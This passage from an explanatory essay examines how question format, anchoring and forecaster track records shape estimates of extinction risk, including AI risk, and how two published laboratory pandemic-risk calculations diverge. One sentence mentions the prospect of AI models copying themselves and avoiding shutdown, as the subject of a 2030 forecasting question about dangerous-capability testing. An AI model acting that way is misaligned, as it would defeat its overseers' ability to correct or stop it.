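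AI still accounts for a similar share of the extinction risk in both sets of answers, two fifths in the first and half in the second. These shares are one median divided by another, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals think.

### Two changes at once

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which change lowered the answers. The format could have done so because most percentages that people meet in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write "1" without considering 0.00001. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, where X can run into the millions. A list of rare events might also lower the answers in any format, by reminding people how small a probability can be.

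To separate the two, researchers would need to assign people at random to four groups:

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 percent in the institute's survey | not tested |
| Ten examples | not tested | 1 in 15 million in the institute's survey |

The two missing groups would show whether the format, the examples or the combination caused the drop. Suppose people who answered as "1 in X" without examples gave a median of 1 in 20,000, and people who saw the examples but answered in percentages gave 0.005 percent, the same probability. Each change alone would then lower the answer a thousandfold, and the two together would be more than enough to explain the whole drop. If both groups stayed near 5 percent, the drop would depend on the combination. The percentage group should also see its examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning), or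 some people will work in one format and convert. A fifth group could see only fairly common events, the rarest being perhaps dying in a car accident at 1 in 100, to show how much the answers depend on which examples the researchers pick.

Persoskie and Downs (2015) used a similar design in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*. A risk ladder is a chart that ranks risks by size. In three experiments, they asked people to estimate unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a ladder or a set of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparisons did not weaken this effect. The comparisons did reduce the number of gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates of more common ones less. This suggests that both of the institute's changes mattered, but it doesn't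 show how much each contributed to a 750,000-fold drop in estimates of something as unfamiliar as extinction.

An older study measured what format alone can do. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents are, using four formats that are mathematically equivalent. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 who have the condition. Another estimated how many survive for each one who dies, which is almost the same as asking for X in "1 in X". The table converts both groups' average answers to deaths per 100,000:

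| Condition | Asked for deaths per 100,000 | Asked for survivors per death | Public health statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 487 | 52 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 31 | 2,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 131 | 16,250 |

Across all 20 conditions, the first group's typical estimate was nearly twice the official rate, and the second group's was less than a fifth of it. The second format was also the least accurate of the four, with individual answers off by a factor of about 33 on average, compared with 10 to 13 for the others. But people ranked the conditions in much the same order in all four formats, and that order was close to the official one, so they knew roughly which conditions are deadlier even though they knew the rates much less well.

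A tenfold gap between formats is much smaller than the institute's. But most people know someone who has survived a heart attack, and this probably keeps their answers within some bounds. They have no such experience to guide their estimates of extinction risk.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment from the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the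 anchor and adjust it until the answer seems plausible, which usually means they stop too soon.

Unlike the random number on the wheel, the institute's examples were meaningful probabilities, so a study that used real statistics is a closer parallel. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students to estimate how many Americans die each year from 41 different causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were about right. The group that heard about cars gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which the researchers thought might be due to anchoring. A researcher can therefore raise or lower people's estimates by choosing which accurate statistic to show them.

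The institute's ten examples may have worked similarly. Both of the lower medians are probabilities somewhat smaller than a newborn's chance of becoming president. A respondent who felt that extinction was even less likely than that would naturally write a number a little above 10 million. The respondent would then have ranked extinction against the listed events, and the list would have determined the probability. A list with even rarer events might have produced a smaller one.

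The first version of the question also had an anchor, because it used a percentage scale from 0 to 100, and people seldom give answers below 0.1 percent on such a scale. So neither 5 percent nor 1 in 15 million is a neutral starting point.

Research on how people read probabilities seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that the same risk looked largest when written as "1 in x", and that perceived risk was 30 percentage points higher in this format than with a plain percentage. Pighin (2023), a review of similar findings, describes an experiment in which more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a 3.7 percent chance.

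These results are consistent with the institute's. If "1 in 20" sounds alarming and "5 percent" sounds modest, a person who thinks extinction unlikely may write 5 percent in one format but choose an X far above 20 in the other. However, the COVID researchers tested this comparison only on risks of 0.1 percent and above, and they saw signs that the gap between formats narrows as risks get smaller, so the effect of format probably explains only a little of the 750,000-fold difference.

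### Whether experts are less affected

Most published estimates of extinction risk come from specialists and forecasters, so it matters whether these groups are as easily swayed as the public. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were probably affected less. Most of the experts had already formed views on the subject, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than other graduates. The employee also said the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team.

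The argument is plausible, but "less" could still mean a large effect. If the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, a change of format would still divide their estimates by 750, turning 5 percent into 1 in 15,000.

Experts' estimates do change with the wording of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50 percent chance of this?" and others in the form "what is the chance of this within 25 years?" Both forms ask about the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent forecaster's answers would agree. The researchers' answers differed between the two forms on every prediction question, so the survey team averaged them.

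There is slight evidence that experts hold their views more firmly than others do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human survival. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept theirs and two lowered them. But ten is a very small sample, and resisting a speaker's arguments is different from resisting the effect of a question's format.

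The format of this survey also ruled out very low answers. Respondents chose among seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5 percent", so someone whose estimate was 1 in 15 million had to tick the same box as someone whose estimate was 4 percent. The analysis counted both as 2.5 percent.

No one appears to have published a comparison of the institute's two formats among experts or superforecasters. The institute has said that finding better ways to elicit low probabilities is a research priority, and the employee said that a project on this was under way. In late 2025 an author of the institute's newer survey of AI forecasts, also speaking personally, said that the survey included tests of framing and that results would follow.

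Readers of the tournament report have suggested remedies that need no list of examples. A survey could ask people to choose a power of ten first and then narrow their answer. It could also show them what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1 percent for extinction by any pandemic and 0.8 percent for extinction by a natural one is saying that four fifths of the danger is natural, and may want to reconsider. Checks like these can make answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still all be far too high or far too low.

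### Precise figures as a sign of competence

The precision of a figure also affects how far other people trust it. Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014) found that people take a precise number as a sign of confidence and prefer advice from those who give precise numbers. This is often sensible in ordinary life, since a shopkeeper who says there are 212 tins in stock has probably counted them, while one who says "about 200" probably hasn't.

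The inference fails when the precision comes from somewhere else. Statisticians can give the chance of dying from lightning as 1 in 300,000 because they have death certificates to count. A respondent who rates extinction as less likely than death by lightning on the same scale produces a number that looks just as well founded. If someone later quotes "1 in 15 million" without the list of examples, readers cannot tell that nobody counted or calculated anything. The figure then also fails the test for inherited false precision, because it comes partly from the records of other risks and has no range to show how little evidence those records provide about extinction.

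People often give round numbers when they are unsure, so a round answer can reflect what they know more accurately than an exact one. How often they do this also depends on the response format. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100 percent when they marked a point on a line than when they typed a number, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. A researcher who switches from a box to a line will therefore collect answers that look more exact, even though respondents know no more.

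Stated confidence isn't a very good guide to accuracy either. At the Harvard event, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 to 28 percent in about an hour. The audience had heard arguments in that time but had no outcomes to check their estimates against.

### Reported beliefs and the truth

Many of the institute's respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one. If so, they built both of their answers on the spot from a vague sense that extinction is unlikely and the scale the question offered, and neither answer is closer to a real belief than the other. The experiments on causes of death suggest that people's vague sense of risk can still be informative about which risks are larger. Survey answers may be more useful for comparing risks than for estimating any one of them, although for extinction nobody can check the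 ranking or the estimate.

There is a reasonable case for preferring the lower answer, but it assumes that extinction is a rare event, which is the point in dispute. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Participants couldn't correct these biases even when the researchers explained the sources, such as vivid or frequent publicity, and told them to avoid the biases. Since comparison risks reduced the overestimates in the experiments by Persoskie and Downs, the answers people gave after seeing examples should be better if extinction is rare. But if the true chance were 10 percent, a list that included lightning deaths and future presidents would have moved people's answers away from it.

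The higher answer is close to the experts' median, which could count in its favor, but the experts also gave percentages, so the agreement could partly reflect the shared format. Answering in survivors per death, the format most like "1 in X", made people underestimate risks whose size is known, which also counts somewhat against 1 in 15 million.

The correct answer may not lie between the two estimates. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320, so both medians were far too low, and averaging them would not have come close.

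Averaging the institute's answers is also a problem because the result depends heavily on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent, which is more than 400 times the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 17,000. The survey data give no reason to prefer either average.

To find out which format is more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the information that each participant saw, so they knew the right answers. Ordinary people's intuitions could be highly accurate, but accuracy depended strongly on how they were asked. People did better when they laid out a whole distribution on a screen and the researchers calculated the statistics from it than when they stated the statistics themselves. It would be reasonable to try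 that method on extinction, but relying on it there would also mean extrapolating, because it was tested on data that participants had seen.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives to 2100 would tell us little about whether 1 in 15 million or 5 percent was the better estimate, because both make survival likely. Even the 5 percent estimate gives survival a 95 percent chance, so surviving would shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.05.

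## Forecasting tournaments: whether a track record carries over

There was little reason to trust the college graduates' estimates of extinction risk, whichever format they used. Superforecasters are more credible because they have often been right before, but their record comes from questions about the next few months of world politics. Anyone who relies on that record for the year 2100 assumes that their accuracy extends to forecasts nearly eight decades ahead and to an event with no precedent.

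### The short-range record

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments run for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as North Korea setting off a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and each year the organisers named the top 2 percent of them superforecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that superforecasters generally kept their lead, whereas most would have fallen back the next year if they had reached the top by luck alone.

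A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, an analysis of thousands of forecasters over three years, reports that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with about 3 percent overconfidence. But someone who gives the base rate every time is also well calibrated, and adds nothing about the particular case. Tournaments therefore use the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

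Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Untrained people who worked alone averaged 0.189 in the project, and superforecasters averaged 0.093.

Many intelligence analysts prefer words like "likely" to numbers, because they think numbers claim a precision that nobody has about world politics. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 of the project's forecasts. They divided the probability scale into a few equal categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category and measured how much the Brier scores rose:

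| Number of categories | All forecasters, mean rise | Superforecasters, mean rise | Superforecasters, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 12 percent | 236 percent | 55 percent |
| 2 | 31 percent | 562 percent | 142 percent |

The superforecasters' means are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. A forecast of 2 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Moving it to 7 percent, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, raises the score to 0.0049, twelve times worse, even though 7 percent is not a bad forecast. The medians are a better guide, and they still show that the fine distinctions carried information. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate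 forecasters.

Tournament questions are very different from questions about extinction. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that the data can't describe horizons of several years. They also found that the average superforecaster could make use of about 11 categories of probability. Eleven equal categories are each about nine percentage points wide, so a 0.4 percent risk and a 3 percent risk both fall in the lowest. Superforecasters did benefit from precision at that end of the scale, but checking whether someone can tell those two risks apart takes a great many questions, because only about four in 1,000 events should happen at 0.4 percent and about 30 at 3 percent.

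*Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, attributes superforecasters' calibration to short horizons, a history of similar events and the chance to correct course. It concludes that their record is no evidence of how accurate their estimate for an unprecedented event would be. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already conceded part of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they considered forecasting tournaments badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The essay's conclusion may still be too strong, because some habits of good forecasters, such as starting from base rates, might help over any time horizon, and researchers can look for evidence that they do.

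### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. They worked on the tournament's 172 questions first alone and then in teams. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, the institute tried bonuses for participants who explained their forecasts persuasively and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

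*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was no larger on any other topic. Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

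Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people search for confirming evidence when outcomes are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This pattern fits their explanation, but it could also arise if those believers sincerely expect the danger to come late.

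The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. The experts who stayed may have been those who found the subject most pressing.

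The institute published narrow confidence intervals with its medians. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom. But the interval shows where the median would probably fall if the institute repeated the exercise with similar people. It reflects only sampling error, not uncertainty about the risk itself.

### The first 38 results

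By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute scored them and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

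| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

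How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the figures in each column would give the experts' forecasts about 65 times as much support as the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, much as the mortgage securities depended on one housing market. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts have only two to four times as much support.

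Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, so they were more accurate than the experts where progress was slow and less accurate where it was fast.

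Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

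The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions. Applied to human extinction, the same rule gives a probability of zero, and it would be right every year until extinction happened. Good scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of who would recognise a break with the past.

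### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results undermine a common argument for the lower figure on AI, that superforecasters are more accurate than experts. In this tournament the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants did not lean towards low estimates. The results don't support the higher figure either.

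The data can't rule out a weak link between forecasting skill and risk estimates. With between 100 and 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 or 0.2 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If half of the variation in scores was luck and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates was 0.3, the expected correlation in the data would be about 0.21, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. Nearly all the participants were also much better forecasters than the public, and the effect of skill is harder to detect among people who are all skilled.

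A correlation of zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk wouldn't prove that skill fails to carry over, even if it were measured perfectly. Suppose the true risk is 2 percent, skilled forecasters all answer close to 2 percent, and unskilled ones scatter evenly above and below it. Skill then carries over completely, but both groups have the same median and the correlation is zero. Researchers would have to compare the spread of each group's answers to detect the difference. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that skill carries over either, because good short-range forecasters might all misjudge events without precedent in the same way. The institute measured whether accurate forecasters hold different views on long-run risk, but nobody can yet measure whether those views are correct.

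The Cosmos Institute's essay concludes that people should stop using such numbers to allocate money. It argues that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on one probability, by funding several approaches and setting thresholds for observable harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, answers a similar doubt by saying that decision-makers who give no number still rely on implicit forecasts. Both points can be true. An explicit number is easier to criticise than a hidden one, but governments have no good reason, based on the record so far, to act on 0.38 percent instead of 3 percent.

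### Forecasts over 25 years

Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce, partly because old predictions are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of this research, adds that even a precise prediction may be impossible to check if nobody still reliably measures the quantity it was about.

The best available test comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The subjects were chosen because they change slowly but do change. Forecasters estimated the chance of each change within 5, 10 and 25 years, including the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that their borders would move. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts once 25 years had passed, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

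On nuclear weapons, experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). The experts clearly beat the no-change rule at 10 and 25 years. They also beat a rule that always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. They overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did. On borders, experts had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

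So people can sometimes foresee events 25 years ahead, which counts against the claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless. But the study compared people by their knowledge of a subject, not by their accuracy on earlier questions, so it does not test whether superforecasters' track records carry over to long-range questions. If anything, it supports listening to specialists on some topics. The study was also very small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on just three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

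Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb. A nuclear war, the kind of event people most want to foresee, would have erased that lead and with it the evidence of the experts' skill.

The study provides no evidence about very small probabilities, because participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5 percent down to zero. Nearly two thirds of the answers were zeros. On that scale, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters and experts would have given the same answer on extinction from AI.

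Long horizons also require arithmetic that many people get wrong. If a war has a 1 percent chance of starting each year, independently of other years, then

chance within 100 years = 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

but people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and someone who averages the yearly risks would still say 1 percent. Skill with probabilities should help here at any range. It helps only with combining the yearly figures, though, and not with finding them.

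### Where the disagreement comes from

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

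The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well.

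The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. The tournament's results on AI progress are therefore less relevant to the dispute over extinction risk than they seem. Superforecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve, but someone can correct that mistake and still think extinction very unlikely.

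The groups disagreed about what would follow: how long AI would take to far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent respectively, for a group of very bad outcomes that also included a halving of the population and widespread misery.

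These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps more than the worried group did. These are choices of reference class and method, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show which choices are right for AI.

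### What the questions for 2030 could settle

The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy over about two years and over about eight, which will directly test whether skill at shorter-range forecasts carries over to longer-range ones. If the best forecasters of 2024 are still the best in 2030, their record will deserve more weight for forecasts about eight years ahead.

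A single question may be less informative than its subject suggests. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups thought "no" much more likely.

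Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions whose answers would bring the two camps closer together, with limited success. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had, and the worried group said years of progress without one would reassure them. Yet the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite camps only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

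The institute illustrates why such questions move people so little with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and has found an informative question with a 20 percent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to about 3.4 percent, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4 percent. Either way, she would remain far below someone who started at 25 percent. The institute considers it an open question how far to trust one camp's estimate for 2100, even if that camp turns out to be right about the AI of 2030.

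## How far the answer depends on the comparison chosen

The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 project disagreed partly because they compared AI with different things. An analyst can test how much such a choice matters through sensitivity analysis, keeping the question fixed, changing one input at a time and recording how much the answer changes. This works best when people who disagree have published their calculations, as both sides did in a 2014 and 2015 dispute over whether laboratory research might start a pandemic.

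### Two estimates from one set of accident reports

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and worked out roughly how likely such research was to start a pandemic. They used accident reports that American laboratories had sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. In 2,044 laboratory-years of work with restricted pathogens and toxins, four people caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four. Models of contagion gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one worker infected with a contagious influenza virus would set off a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives

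(4 / 2,044) × (0.05 to 0.60) ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001

or between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had led one of the experiments that started the dispute. When Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium, Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense", according to Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*. A month later, Fouchier published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). It starts from the same CDC reports and concludes that infections that spread to others would arise from his ten-person laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

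The table lists every step at which the two calculations differ, and how much each step lowers Fouchier's answer:

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Lowers the answer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4, none of them viral | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Size of the laboratory | the average, about 34 people | 10 people | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | no adjustment | × 0.1 | 10 |
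| Vaccinated staff | no adjustment | × 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | × 0.2 | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | no adjustment | × 0.01 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | × 0.01 | 100 |
| Virus less contagious than pandemic strains | no adjustment | × 0.5 | 2 |

Multiplied together, the factors come to about 39 million. The calculations first differ over whether infections with bacteria are evidence about work with viruses, but that choice of reference class changes the answer only fourfold. The vaccine and drug figures, which Fouchier took from studies of influenza in the general population, contribute a factor of 14. The other four adjustments, for containment, the amount of virus given off, quarantine and contagiousness, contribute a factor of 200,000, and he chose their sizes largely by judgement.

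### What the absence of viral infections shows

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, published in the same journal, says they knew of no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories. It also corrects Fouchier's statistics. He had treated zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof of a rate below one in 2,044, but the zero-event formula gives a limit three times as high, or 0.15 percent a year. This is about three quarters of the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had originally used.

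Even a limit of 0.15 percent is too low for level 3 work on viruses, because the 2,044 years also include work on bacteria and work at other biosafety levels. No public source gives separate figures for each. If level 3 work on viruses made up a third of the total, the limit would be 0.44 percent, more than twice the rate in dispute. This narrower class fits Fouchier's laboratory better, but it has too few years of data to show that the laboratory is safer.

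The zero also depends on counting only American laboratories over seven years. Lipsitch and Inglesby list accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) adds the influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and calls a laboratory accident its most likely origin. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977 and that laboratories then had little containment. These cases show that such accidents can happen, but they can't be turned into a rate because nobody has counted the laboratory-years behind them.

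Fouchier had also objected that infections caught in laboratories rarely spread. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that none of the 11 infections in the CDC data, at all biosafety levels, passed to a second person. Eleven cases without onward spread rule out only a chance of spread above about 24 percent, which is well within the 5 to 60 percent range that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Even that limit assumes that bacteria are a fair guide to influenza, which Fouchier himself denied when he counted the infections.

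### Precautions that depend on each other

Fouchier multiplied the effects of his precautions as if they were independent, but drugs and quarantine both require somebody to notice the exposure. By his figures, the two together lower the risk 500-fold. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they lower it only about tenfold, because the unnoticed tenth gets neither. One in ten is not a pessimistic guess, since Rozell cites an estimate that 5 to 15 percent of laboratory escapes would go undetected.

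Three accidents at the CDC in 2014 bypassed such precautions. In each, staff moved material out of a containment laboratory, wrongly believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Vaccinating everyone in that laboratory would not have protected people in the laboratory that received the material. Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the CDC data already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They thought vaccines and drugs would cut the amount of virus an infected person sheds by a factor of five to eight, and only if someone detected the infection in time.

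Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten for better containment arbitrary, and Fouchier later described it as an explicit assumption that needed further analysis. He was surely right that his laboratory was safer than average, and they agreed that a full assessment should allow for such measures. But his estimate of one in 33 billion a year is so low that even a small chance of a mistake in his argument would greatly raise the overall risk. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000 a year, the bottom of his critics' range, the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg gives an overall risk of about one in 10 million a year. That is more than 3,000 times his figure.

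### The unit of measurement

The choice of unit changed the answer more than the choice between bacteria and viruses did. The CDC data include four infections among people with 70,000 person-years of access, or one per 17,500 person-years. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 106 full-time years. The second rate is about 165 times the first. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that people approved to enter a laboratory vary greatly in how much time they spend there, so a year of approval may involve very little exposure.

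Estimates can also agree but look different because they use different units. Rozell reports that Klotz and Sylvester, who counted at least 42 laboratories working on such viruses, put the chance of a pandemic from this work at 5 to 27 percent over ten years. The figure is far higher than one in 10,000 largely because it covers 420 laboratory-years (42 laboratories for ten years). Over that period, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates give a chance of 4 to 34 percent, while Fouchier's gives one in 80 million. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) later multiplied a 3 in 10,000 chance of an infection reaching the community by a 10 percent chance of a pandemic to get 3 in 100,000.

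Both sides published a roughly tenfold range, and both ranges come from the same input, the 5 to 60 percent chance of wide spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated the infection rate as exactly 0.2 percent, although a count of four is compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. They did call the calculation illustrative and list reasons why it might be too high or too low, which is more than Fouchier did for his final figure. The two ranges are still far apart, and the gap between them is a better guide to the transfer uncertainty than either range. Readers could not have seen that gap if only one side had published.

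### The official assessment

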